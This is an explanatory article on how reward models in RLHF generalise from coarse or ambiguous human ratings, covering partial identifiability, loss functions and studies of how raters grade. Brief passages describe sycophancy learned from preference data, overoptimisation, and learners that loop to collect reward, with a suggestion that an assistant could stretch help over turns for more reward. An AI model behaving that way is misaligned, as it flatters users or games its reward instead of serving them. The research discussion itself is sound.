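# How AI models generalise from coarse or ambiguous human ratings

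## What does a rating tell a learning system, and what does it leave open?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries things out, receives a number (the reward) after each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Somebody has to write the formula for the reward, which is easy for chess and very hard for "give helpful advice". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as the variant that learns from human feedback instead of a hand-built formula. Most people first saw its results in ChatGPT. Developers still use it, along with other methods, after pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text.

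*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) sets out the textbook version in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human judgements of its answers and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer, including answers nobody has rated. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The language model being adjusted is called the policy, an older reinforcement learning term for a rule that determines which output to produce in each situation. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the human judgements, but they have the same difficulty.

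A thumbs up gives one bit of information about an answer that may run to several hundred words, and the record looks the same whether the answer was superb or barely good enough. Training on such records could produce a policy that does as well as possible, one that does just enough, one whose answers resemble those people accepted before, or one whose answers merely look good to the rater, because all four fit the data.

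### Kinds of label

A coarse rating is a label with few levels. The simplest kind has two, as when code passes or fails its tests, or a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down under a chatbot's reply. Lambert gives the example of a 1 to 5 scale, on which a 5 goes to answers that are correct, clear and notably helpful, and a 3 means "acceptable, but nothing special". People often call any such scale a Likert scale, although in RLHF the term usually refers to a scale for comparing two answers, where 1 means that A is much better and 5 means that B is. In a pairwise preference, the rater sees two replies to a question such as "How can I sleep better?" and picks one, without indicating how much better it is.

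Some labels are detailed when collected but lose that detail before training. Lambert notes that in its early RLHF work, Anthropic had raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-level scale, then reduced each mark to which response the rater preferred before training the reward model.

Ratings and comparisons leave out different information. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) study how to find the best handful of items in a large pool when each human judgement has a cost. They argue that a few thumbs up or down show roughly how good an item is but are an inefficient way to rank the good items, and that one evaluator's thumbs up may not mean the same as another's. Comparisons rank the good items well but don't show how good the items are overall. Lambert similarly notes that the preferred answer in a pair of training examples may be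 wrong, only less so than the other. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that, under the usual assumption about how people choose, unlimited comparisons determine the difference between any two total scores, but adding the same constant to every total leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone can't establish the score at which an answer becomes good enough.

A rater's pass mark is the quality at which they switch from rejecting to accepting. It is usually invisible, but sometimes the designers set it themselves. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025), a language model had to guess a set of preferences, and a similarity measure scored each guess. Guesses that scored above a threshold got a reward of 1, and the rest got 0. When the threshold was below about 0.80, nearly every guess got the reward, and when it was above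 about 0.95, almost none did. Either way, the model had too little to learn from. The researchers settled on 0.88, so a guess that scored 0.89 got the same reward as one that scored 0.99.

### Three answers and a pass mark of 5

If we could measure the true quality of three answers to one question on a scale from 0 to 10, they might score 3, 6 and 9. A rater who accepts anything from 5 upward would label them fail, pass and pass. The learning system receives the answers and the labels but not the scale. From these it has to learn a rule that scores answers, where a score above zero predicts a pass.

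If a rater gives −1 to an answer of quality 4 and 1 to an answer of quality 6, at least three scoring rules fit both ratings. The first gives −1 to any answer below 5 and 1 to all others. The second subtracts 5 from the answer's quality. The third matches the second up to a quality of 6, then takes off a sixth of a point for each further point of quality. A rule like the third can arise naturally, because a system that scores answers by their resemblance to accepted ones will give its highest scores near 6 if most of the accepted answers were about that good.

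| Quality | Label | Step | Line | Hump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | fail | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 6 | pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | pass | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

Every rule in the table gets every label right, but the rules disagree on how the 9 compares with the 6. The step scores them equally, the line puts the 9 ahead by three points, and the hump puts the 6 ahead by half a point.

The labels rule out a scoring rule that peaks at 6 and falls equally fast on both sides. Such a rule would give the 3 and the 9 the same label, since both are three points from the peak, but the 3 failed and the 9 passed. The pass on the 9 rules out any rule under which excellent work fails, but not one under which excellent work passes with a lower score than ordinary work.

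More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If the same strict rater labelled a million answers, all three rules would still fit perfectly. Theorists call this partial identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out its extent for several kinds of feedback, in the limit of infinite data, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They also found that an inconsistent judge can be more informative than a consistent one. Perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the order of the options, but if the judge errs more often when two options are close, the error rate also reveals how far apart they are.

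Their theorem concerns comparisons, but the reasoning seems to apply to pass and fail ratings too. If a rater judged the same answers many times, and passed the 6 four times in five and the 9 nearly always, those frequencies would count against both the step and the hump. But Skalse and colleagues stress that the inference depends heavily on the rater's errors having exactly the form the theory assumes. It also needs repeated judgements of the same answer, and a thumbs up in a chat window is normally a single judgement by one person.

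That paper also makes the useful point that whether ambiguity matters depends on what the score is used for. A company that filters out failing answers can use any of the three rules, because all of them remove the 3 and keep the rest. The ambiguity becomes a problem when training pushes a policy to raise its score, because the push continues above the pass mark, where the rules give different results.

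Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of all reward functions that fit the feedback the feasible set. Further feedback can shrink it. A single comparison in which the rater prefers the 9 to the 6 would remove both the step and the hump. They say most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. In the example, producing the 6 loses three points if the line is right, and producing the 9 loses half a point if the hump is right, which favours the 9. This calculation is only illustrative, because the slope of the hump was picked for the example and a different scaling could reverse the result. The choice depends on which reward functions are admitted to the set and how much could be lost under each.

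### A pass as a minimum, a target or a ceiling

Policy training raises the score under any of these three rules. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists several assumptions that RLHF inherited from older fields, including that a higher reward score corresponds to better behaviour. The three rules satisfy that assumption to different degrees because they give their highest scores to different behaviour.

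If the score behaves like the line, the pass mark is a minimum, and the policy keeps improving its answers after they pass. If it behaves like the step, the pass mark is a target, and the policy improves only until its answers pass reliably. Because the answers vary in quality, the step still rewards a safety margin, but the benefit of widening it shrinks quickly. For example, if quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the pass mark is 5, about one answer in six fails when the average is 6, and about one in 740 when it is 8. If the score behaves like the hump, the pass mark is a ceiling, and the policy stays near it although it could do better.

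The last clause of that definition excludes a policy whose answers are all rated 6 because it can't do better. Diagnosing a ceiling therefore requires independent evidence of what the policy can do.

None of these shapes is inherently wrong, and robotics designers choose among them deliberately. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a step-shaped reward, which registers only whether the robot has reached its goal, with one that grows as the distance to the goal shrinks. The second reward peaks at the goal and falls off on every side. That is correct for a gripper that should stop at a certain point, because overshooting is an error. A peak may also suit the length of a summary, but surely not the correctness of a medical answer. With human ratings, the shape emerges from training without anyone choosing it.

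### Which property did the rater grade?

So far the example has assumed that the rule is about quality. But if the three answers are 40, 150 and 400 words long, "anything over 100 words passes" fits the labels as well as "anything of quality 5 or more". A rule about confident tone or tidy formatting might fit too. This ambiguity is separate from the one about the region above the mark, and the two combine, because a rule about length could take the shape of a line, a step or a hump, just as a rule about quality could.

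*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the two answers in a preference pair usually differ in many respects, some of them irrelevant to the choice, while the label records only that one is better. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, the two texts are replies to the same Reddit post and may not be comparable in other ways. People also upvote such posts for different, unstated reasons, which can lead to rewards that don't generalise, according to *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the learned score as representing whatever aspects of the answers the rater used to judge the examples in the data.

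Some of the wrong properties come from the raters. Lambert lists sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of truth), wordiness and formatting habits among the biases that models pick up from preference data. He considers the last two easier to detect and correct. This makes sense, since anyone can count words, but telling a true answer from a flattering one requires knowing the truth.

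The two ambiguities, which property the rating tracks and what shape the score follows as that property increases, need different fixes. If the rater replaced pass and fail with exact grades of 3, 6 and 9, the grades would rule out both the step and the hump. But length would still increase with the grades, so a rule that rewards length would still fit them. A "fail" on one long, polished and false answer would be strong evidence against rewarding length and polish, but it wouldn't help settle whether a 9 should outscore a 6. It is harmful to get the shape right and the property wrong, because if the score keeps rising with the appearance of quality, training goes on adding polish without limit. That is one route to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the real quality falls.

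### What settles the reading

If the labels fit all of these rules, something else must determine which one the model learns. Most of that influence comes from four parts of the training process, which developers rarely choose with this effect in mind.

The loss function partly determines what a model learns from pass/fail ratings. It measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and training reduces it. Suppose three answers of quality 3, 6 and 9 are rated fail, pass and pass. If a reward model is trained with squared error to output 1 for every pass and 0 for every fail, the best possible fit gives the 6 and the 9 the same score, so the formula itself creates a step between fail and pass. Another option is to pair each pass with a fail and apply the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. The pairs are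 then 6 over 3 and 9 over 3. No pair compares 9 with 6, so the loss leaves their order open.

What a model learns from a rating can also depend on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the policy. Common methods sample several answers to a question and reinforce those that scored above the group's average. If the reward is pass or fail and every answer passes, none is above average and the update is zero. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) shows this for problems that a model almost always solves. On such problems, training gives the model no push to do better than pass, even if the person who wrote the test meant a pass as the minimum.

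How a model generalises from ratings also depends on what it learned in pretraining. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each, all on the same preference data. The 25 reward models had nearly equal accuracy on data like their training data. At the largest model size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 candidate answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

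Some of that disagreement is probably harmless, since several of the 16 candidates may be about equally good. But in the same experiment, reward models also scored one another's top-scoring answers, and models with different pretraining scored an answer significantly lower than the model that had ranked it first. The gap persisted in larger models, though the largest in that comparison had only 3 billion parameters.

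Later work found that reward models trained on the same ratings can favour different values depending on their base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, build on an earlier observation about two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but from different base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The team found a similar pattern across ten leading reward models, with Llama-based models favouring words related to achievement and Gemma-based models favouring words related to attachment. They traced this difference to the probabilities that the base models assigned to such words before any preference training.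 When they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference reappeared and proved durable. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) also reports that changing only the base model led to large differences in final performance, although it used one small dataset throughout, and more data might narrow them.

This evidence is mostly about which property a model learns. It doesn't show that prior knowledge also affects whether the model learns a line or a hump, though a model that has read millions of reviews and marked essays has presumably learned something about what lies above "acceptable". An experiment in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) suggests that the content of the labels matters as well as their form. Reward models that learned to score harmful answers higher also did so on open-ended general questions. Control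 models trained with the same optimiser and number of steps learned a harmless preference for politer answers, but did not carry it over to those questions.

The remaining influence is the training context, the text that accompanies an answer when the model learns from its label. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary* treats adding a description of the user's persona before the prompt as a partial remedy for underspecified preferences, because the description supplies the criterion that a bare upvote omits. Ordinary ratings lack this added context. A rater who gives a 3 has a guideline that describes it as "acceptable, but nothing special", but the training record usually keeps only the 3.

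## What do human raters mean by the grades they give?

Real raters are less consistent than the one in the three-answer example, who was assumed to have one idea of quality and one fixed pass mark. They may judge an answer differently when they see it beside another, they disagree about how good an answer must be to pass, and they sometimes praise or punish the same behaviour depending on what the learner did before. The evidence on grading and comparing comes from answers written by a language model. Most of the evidence on praise and punishment comes from simple games in which people trained a cartoon dog, and it is less clear how far it applies to chatbots.

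### Grading one answer and comparing two

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether people's grades agree with people's comparisons, using 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, graded the 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen other workers saw the answers in pairs and either chose the better one or marked them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers pooled three of the four judgements. They converted the grades into comparisons, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4. They also ran the test on about 42,000 pairs with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge.

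| Grades against comparisons | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Grades tie, comparison picks a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Grades pick a winner, comparison ties | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two methods disagreed on about 60% of pairs, but in most of those cases one method produced a tie. When both groups of people picked a winner, they picked opposite ones about a third of the time, compared with half the time expected by chance.

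Some of this is surely noise. When one person's comparison was checked against the majority of three others, the two agreed only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side said "equal". Noise would also explain why the pairs with opposite winners were closer in quality, with an average gap of 1.28 points between their grades, against 1.58 where the winners matched. A cleaner test would have had two separate groups do the same task, to measure how much people disagree when the format stays the same.

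The raters' written explanations are better evidence that the format changes what people look for. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling" and following a long list of rules. Both answers broke the rules. One was a plain question about which person was better at peeling oranges, and the other was a rambling story about two people sharing the juice. The raters who graded the answers checked the rules and found a missing blank, names used too often and too many words. They gave the plain question 4, 4 and 5, and the story 2, 1 and 2. The raters who compared them preferred the story by two to one, and one called the plain question "kind of boring in comparison".

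The explanations support the claim that a grade and a comparison can rest on different properties of the same answer. They don't establish that graders care about rules and comparers care about charm, since the paper's abstract mentions a pair with roughly the opposite pattern, in which the denser answer got the higher grade and accuracy decided the comparison.

The difference between grades and comparisons also mattered in training, where the method that looked better depended on how people judged the results. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's grades and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When they judged by comparing, the comparison-trained model raised Alpaca's win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the grade-trained model raised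 it to 39.2%. When they judged by grading, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 4.3 points and the grade-trained model by 5.

### Where "good" begins

About 80% of the grades in that study were above 4, the midpoint of the scale. People gave a large share of the answers a perfect 7, but GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a 7 less than 5% of the time and mostly chose 5 or 6. Yet both had the same guidelines, which reserved a 7 for answers the rater could not think how to improve.

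Alpaca probably didn't give so many answers that were beyond improvement, given how often people preferred DaVinci-003's answers in the later test. One rater justified a 7 with "This response meets the task requirements", and another wrote that the answer followed the rules and was easy to understand. For these raters, the top grade seems to have meant only that an answer was acceptable. Bansal and colleagues also describe a pair of answers where the graders' comments on the good one mostly just noted that it followed the instruction, while their comments on the bad one typically named a single fault. If people grade by looking for faults, an answer without any gets full marks and a much better answer can't get more, so the 6 and the 9 in the earlier example would both receive a 7.

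Bunching of this kind makes a seven-level scale behave like a coarser one. People gave both answers the same grade in 40.8% of pairs, while people who compared the answers directly called 30.9% of pairs equal. The figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo were 57.4% and 47.1%. The model's grades also bunched lower on the scale than people's, so its 6 may mean the same as a person's 7. This matters to anyone who mixes human and AI grades in one dataset. Newer models may use the scale differently.

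Raters also differ from one another. One person's grade differed on average by 1.08 points from the rounded average of three other people's grades, which is a lot when most grades fall between 5 and 7. If a developer counted grades of 5 and above as passes, the plain question about peeling oranges would pass with one of its three graders and fail with the other two.

That average doesn't distinguish a rater who is lenient about everything from one who liked a particular answer. Steady differences in leniency can even be useful. If three raters have pass marks of 4, 6 and 8, an answer of quality 5 gets one pass, a 7 gets two and a 9 gets three, so the number of passes rises with quality even though each rater gives only a pass or a fail. This works only up to the strictest rater's mark, and only if the raters see a similar mix of answers, because if the lenient rater grades all the poetry,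 the system will learn that poetry is good.

Middle grades are the least clear. On the 1 to 5 scale that Lambert describes, a 3 is still a pass. One of Bansal's raters gave the plain peeling question a 4 out of 7 because it was relevant and harmless but only partly followed the instructions. Many people would call that a fail. A developer who knows only that an answer got the middle grade can't tell whether the rater thought it passed.

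The "equal" label has a similar problem. The human raters' button read "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", so it covered two excellent answers as well as two useless ones. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the researchers recorded "equal" whenever the model changed its choice after they swapped the order of the answers. That label shows that the model's choice was unstable, and the answers may or may not have been equally good. The usual way of training a reward model on comparisons can't use ties, so the researchers discarded them all.

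### Better than last time

All of these raters judged finished answers from a model that wasn't changing. People who train a learner over time also see it improve or get worse, and this affects their feedback.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels were a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats, with "do nothing" at zero.

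The workers' feedback had no effect on the dog, because the researchers had programmed its behaviour in advance. Each dog made two runs that matched its description as bad, alright or good, and then every dog made the same "alright" third run. Workers gave the first step of that third run an average of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The difference between the bad condition and each of the other two was statistically significant, but the difference between alright and good was not.

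So "good" may mean "better than last time". In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the relative gain from taking a certain action compared with the average action in the same situation. The formula is A = Q − V, where Q is the expected total reward after taking the action and V is the expected total if the learner behaves as usual. For a single chatbot answer, the advantage is the answer's quality minus the average quality of the model's answers to that question. An answer of quality 6 has an advantage of 2 if the model averages 4, and −2 if the model averages 8. Once the model gives answers of quality 6 every time, another 6 has an advantage of zero.

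MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback of this kind is good teaching. A trainer can praise a mediocre step while the learner is doing worse, criticise it once the learner can do better, and stop commenting on whatever the learner has mastered. But if a learning system treats the feedback as a fixed measure of how good each action is, it lowers its estimate of a mastered step's value as the praise fades, and may unlearn the step. Their algorithm, COACH, avoids this by using the trainer's signal in place of the advantage in the policy update.

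The advantage only roughly describes how people grade, though. If the workers had been reporting advantages, the alright dog's third run would have received about zero, since it was exactly as good as the runs before it. Instead it received the lowest average of the three. Perhaps the workers expected the dog to improve and marked it down when it didn't.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), found a different departure from the theory. Trainers taught a virtual dog that was programmed to improve over four days and then perform perfectly for seven. They gradually reduced their rewards for the correct steps, as the advantage would predict, but the rewards were still clearly positive on the day after the perfect run, when they should have reached zero.

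If people judge chatbots in the same way, their ratings would depend on when they gave them. A rater used to a weak model would pass an answer of quality 6, and a rater used to a strong one would fail it. These labels would contradict each other if the reward model's training data didn't include which model each rater had in mind. But a developer who kept collecting ratings would benefit, because the pass mark would rise as the model improved, and the labels would eventually separate the 6 from the 9. If ratings were collected only once, the pass mark would stay at the level raters expected that year. This is an extrapolation from how people rated dogs on a grid, and it needs testing with people who use a chatbot for months.

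### Praise as a message

Ho and colleagues were mainly interested in what people expect a learner to do with a reward. A trainer might intend a treat as an incentive, something the learner will want more of, or as a message that the step was right. In a task with only one choice, both intentions lead to the same feedback, so the researchers designed a longer task in which the two would lead to different feedback.

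The task used a grid of nine tiles. A dog had to walk from the bottom left corner up and around a path to a house in the top right corner, without entering the garden. In one experiment, 39 people each gave feedback on 24 isolated steps by different dogs. Most people rewarded every step along the path, which is sensible if the reward means "correct". But under the feedback from 36 of the 39, a dog could gain more in rewards than it lost in punishments by walking in a loop, such as up the path and back through the garden to the start. On average, one full lap gave a net reward of 1.20, on a scale where the largest single reward was 1.

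A learner that maximises total reward will therefore never enter the house, because arriving ends the game and no more rewards follow. The trainer could prevent this by rewarding only the arrival, or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the gain. A learner that treats rewards as information about what the trainer wants avoids the problem. It starts with a list of behaviours the trainer might want, works out how likely the feedback would be under each one, and chooses the behaviour that best explains it. Once it has worked out that "up" is correct, it has no reason to go back and get the same feedback again.

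In three further experiments with 180 people each, the trainers taught live learners of both types. All the learners learned to stay on the path. Those that treated the rewards as messages also learned to finish, while those that maximised rewards often moved back and forth collecting praise. The trainers could see this but did not cut their rewards in response. A simulated trainer that rewarded only arrival and punished wrong steps could teach every type of learner, so the task was not too hard.

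People who are punished also seem to read the punishment as a message. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expected harmless punishments that communicated something to work as well as harmful ones.

Trainers who all use feedback to send a message may still mean different things by it. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people by their feedback, 15 graded progress, rewarding steps that brought the dog closer to the house. Another 16 graded whether the move was allowed, rewarding any step onto a permitted tile, even in the wrong direction. Both groups had watched the same dogs with the same instructions. The remaining eight people fell into smaller groups. The ratings were also coarser than the scale allowed. The slider was continuous, but 79% of the responses fell almost exactly on one of its five labelled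 points, though nobody had asked people to use only those.

The loops can't occur when a person rates one finished chatbot answer, because there is nothing to go back and repeat. They could in principle occur when a system collects approval at each turn of a long conversation or each step of a task. An assistant rewarded for every helpful turn could get more reward by spreading its help over more turns.

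A rater's grade for a single answer can mean "this is correct" or "more of this is better". A rater who means the first has no view on what should happen above the pass mark, but policy training keeps optimising beyond it.

People explain more when they can give feedback in words, at least early on. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 104 teachers with 104 human learners in a game about collecting coloured shapes, and let the teachers send chat messages after each of ten rounds. At first the teachers tended to describe what was valuable, for example that light-blue squares were worth a lot. As the learners' scores improved, the teachers shifted towards plain verdicts such as "Keep it up excellent", but they went back to describing after a round in which the learners did badly. The learners had therefore already received the explanations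 that made sense of the praise by the time they heard mostly praise, whereas a model trained on thumbs up and thumbs down gets only verdicts from the start.

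## How do grades become a reward model's score, and what does the score mean?

A grade enters training through the reward model's loss function, for which developers mostly choose one of four formulas. Each rests on a different assumption about how people grade, and the choice affects whether the score has an upper limit and whether a 5 on one question means the same as a 5 on another.

### Four routes from a grade to a score

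Regression is the simplest way to turn grades into a score. The model outputs a number r for each answer, and training reduces the average of (r − h)², where h is the rater's grade. The best fit is the average grade that raters would give the answer. Regression treats the steps between grades as equal, so moving from 1 to 2 counts as much as moving from 3 to 4. The top grade also limits the score, because if everyone gives an answer 4 out of 4, the best fit is 4, and a better answer can't get a higher grade. The network may output 4.3 for an answer unlike any in its training data, but no grade supports that number. When a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the average grade is the share of raters who pass the answer, so regression estimates the chance of a pass.

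A pass/fail classifier gives each answer a score s, which can be any real number. The logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), converts the score into a chance of passing between 0 and 1. The loss is −ln σ(s) for an answer that passed and −ln(1 − σ(s)) for one that failed. If the chance of passing follows this S-shaped curve, s is the log-odds of a pass, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing. Log-odds are 0 when half the raters pass an answer, and they have no upper limit.

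Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which applies σ to the difference between two answers' scores to get the probability that a rater prefers the first. The loss for a pair is −ln σ(winner's score − loser's score). Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions about raters that leads to this formula. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to each of the two values and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal one, and its spread is the same for every pair. Under these assumptions, if one answer is a point better than the other, the same share of raters will prefer it whether both answers are poor or both are excellent.

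We can treat a pass in the same way, as a win against an imaginary answer that is just good enough to pass. The chance of a pass is then σ(r − θ), where r is the answer's score and θ is the pass threshold. Ordinal regression puts several thresholds on one scale: P(grade at least k) = σ(r − θₖ). The model learns the thresholds together with the scores, so the steps between grades needn't be equal. Suppose grades run from 0 to 4, and the model learns a threshold of 1 for a grade of 3 and a threshold of 4 for a grade of 4. An answer with a score of 1 has a 50% chance of getting at least a 3, but only about a 5% chance of getting a 4. For an answer with a score of 4, those chances are about 95% and 50%.

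In this example, the chance of getting exactly a 3, the passing grade, is σ(r − 1) − σ(r − 4). It peaks at a score of 2.5 and then falls, because better answers get 4s instead. A developer who rewarded a policy for this chance would reward answers less as their scores rose above 2.5, as with the hump in the three-answer example. Rewarding the chance of at least a 3 avoids this.

| Route | Loss for one label | What the score estimates | Upper limit |
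|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | (r − h)² | Average grade | Top grade |
| Pass/fail classifier | −ln σ(s) for a pass, −ln(1 − σ(s)) for a fail | Log-odds of a pass | None |
| Bradley–Terry pairs | −ln σ(winner − loser) | Lead over other answers to the same question | None |
| Ordinal regression | −ln[σ(r − θₖ) − σ(r − θₖ₊₁)] | Position relative to the learned thresholds | None |

Raters who compare answers often also grade how much better one is, and developers have tried several ways of using these grades. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews three. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta subtracted a margin from the winner's lead before computing the Bradley–Terry loss, and tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, a winner that leads by 3 has the same loss as a tied pair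 without a margin. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from the chip company NVIDIA, multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the grade. The third method treats the strength of the preference as a probability, for example 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.65 for the weakest.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that people have to pick all these numbers by hand, with no model of how raters grade. With a margin or a multiplier, a bigger lead for the winner always lowers the loss, but with a probability of 0.65, the loss is lowest when the lead is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, and rises if the lead grows further. Afsharrad and colleagues propose ordinal regression on the lead instead, with learned thresholds between seven levels that run from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". A "slightly better" label then keeps the lead within an interval, while a "significantly better" label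 sets only a minimum.

### Ratings of robots' movements

Researchers working with simulated robots developed a separate formula for graded feedback. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), people watched video clips one or two seconds long and put each into one of n classes, such as "bad" and "good". The reward model gives every step in a clip a reward, and the clip's return is the sum of these rewards, with later steps counting slightly less. The researchers rescale each return to a value R, which runs from 0 to 1 across the rated clips. They then divide that range at boundaries b₀ = 0, b₁, ..., bₙ = 1, placed so that each interval holds as many clips as people put into the corresponding class.

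The model takes the chance of class i, Q(i), to be proportional to exp(−k(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁)), where k is larger for more consistent raters. When R lies inside the interval for class i, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive and the class is the most likely one. To get the log-odds between neighbouring classes, divide Q(i) by Q(i−1) and take the logarithm:

ln[Q(i)/Q(i−1)] = −k(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁) + k(R − bᵢ₋₁)(R − bᵢ) = k(bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ₋₁)(R − bᵢ)

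The squared terms cancel, so the log-odds between two neighbouring classes are linear in R and equal zero at the boundary between them. White and colleagues use five equally wide classes and k = 30 as an example. The slope is then 12, so raising a clip's return by 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better class over its neighbour by about 3.3, wherever the clip starts on the scale. With only two classes, the probability of "good" is σ(k(R − b₁)), so the model is a pass/fail classifier.

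The chance of the top class, "very good", keeps rising with the return, because the log-odds between it and every lower class keep rising. White and colleagues write that each class is most likely when the return is in the middle of its interval, which isn't true of the top class. It is true of the exponential expression, and roughly true of the middle classes once the chances are scaled to add up to 1.

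Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried exp(−k(R − mᵢ)²) instead, where mᵢ is the midpoint of the interval. The same division gives a straight line with the same slope. The line may cross zero at a different point, but if all the classes are equally wide, the two formulas are equivalent.

The assumed relationship between return and rating is linear, even when the ratings have only two levels, and that assumption doesn't come from the raters. White and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed to distinguish between two clips with the same rating, and they suggest adding comparisons to do so.

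### Probability or log-odds

Suppose 95% of raters would pass one answer and 99% would pass another. The answers' pass probabilities differ by 0.04, but their log-odds differ by about 1.65.

| Raters who pass the answer | Log-odds of a pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |

A developer who trains a pass/fail classifier can use either the probability of a pass or its log-odds as the reward in policy training, without changing the ratings or the classifier. Going from 95% to 99% is a larger increase in log-odds than going from 50% to 80%, but less than a seventh as large in probability. A pass is therefore close to a target when the reward is the probability, which has little room to rise after 95%, and a minimum when the reward is the log-odds, which keep rising.

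Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), in *RLBFF*, scored answers by log-odds. Their reward model is a language model that reads a conversation, an answer and a principle such as "code readability", and predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle. The reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". Training Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B on this reward raised its score on the chatbot benchmark Arena Hard v2 from 44.0 to 55.6. Training it with a Bradley–Terry reward model instead raised the score to 47.5. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of log-odds, because the Yes/No model also reasoned in writing before each verdict and the Bradley–Terry model didn't.

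A standard formula shows how much the choice between log-odds and probability as the reward could matter. Policy training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) states that the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With log-odds as the reward and β = 1, the multiplier is the odds of a pass. These are 99 to 1 for the better answer and 19 to 1 for the other, so training favours the better answer by a factor of 5.2 relative to the starting model. With probability as the reward and the same β, the factor is 1.04.

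A weaker penalty would raise that 1.04, but it wouldn't close the gap. Suppose the developer lowers β until the probability reward favours a 95% answer over a 50% answer by a factor of 19, as the log-odds reward does. The probability reward then favours the 99% answer over the 95% answer by a factor of only 1.3.

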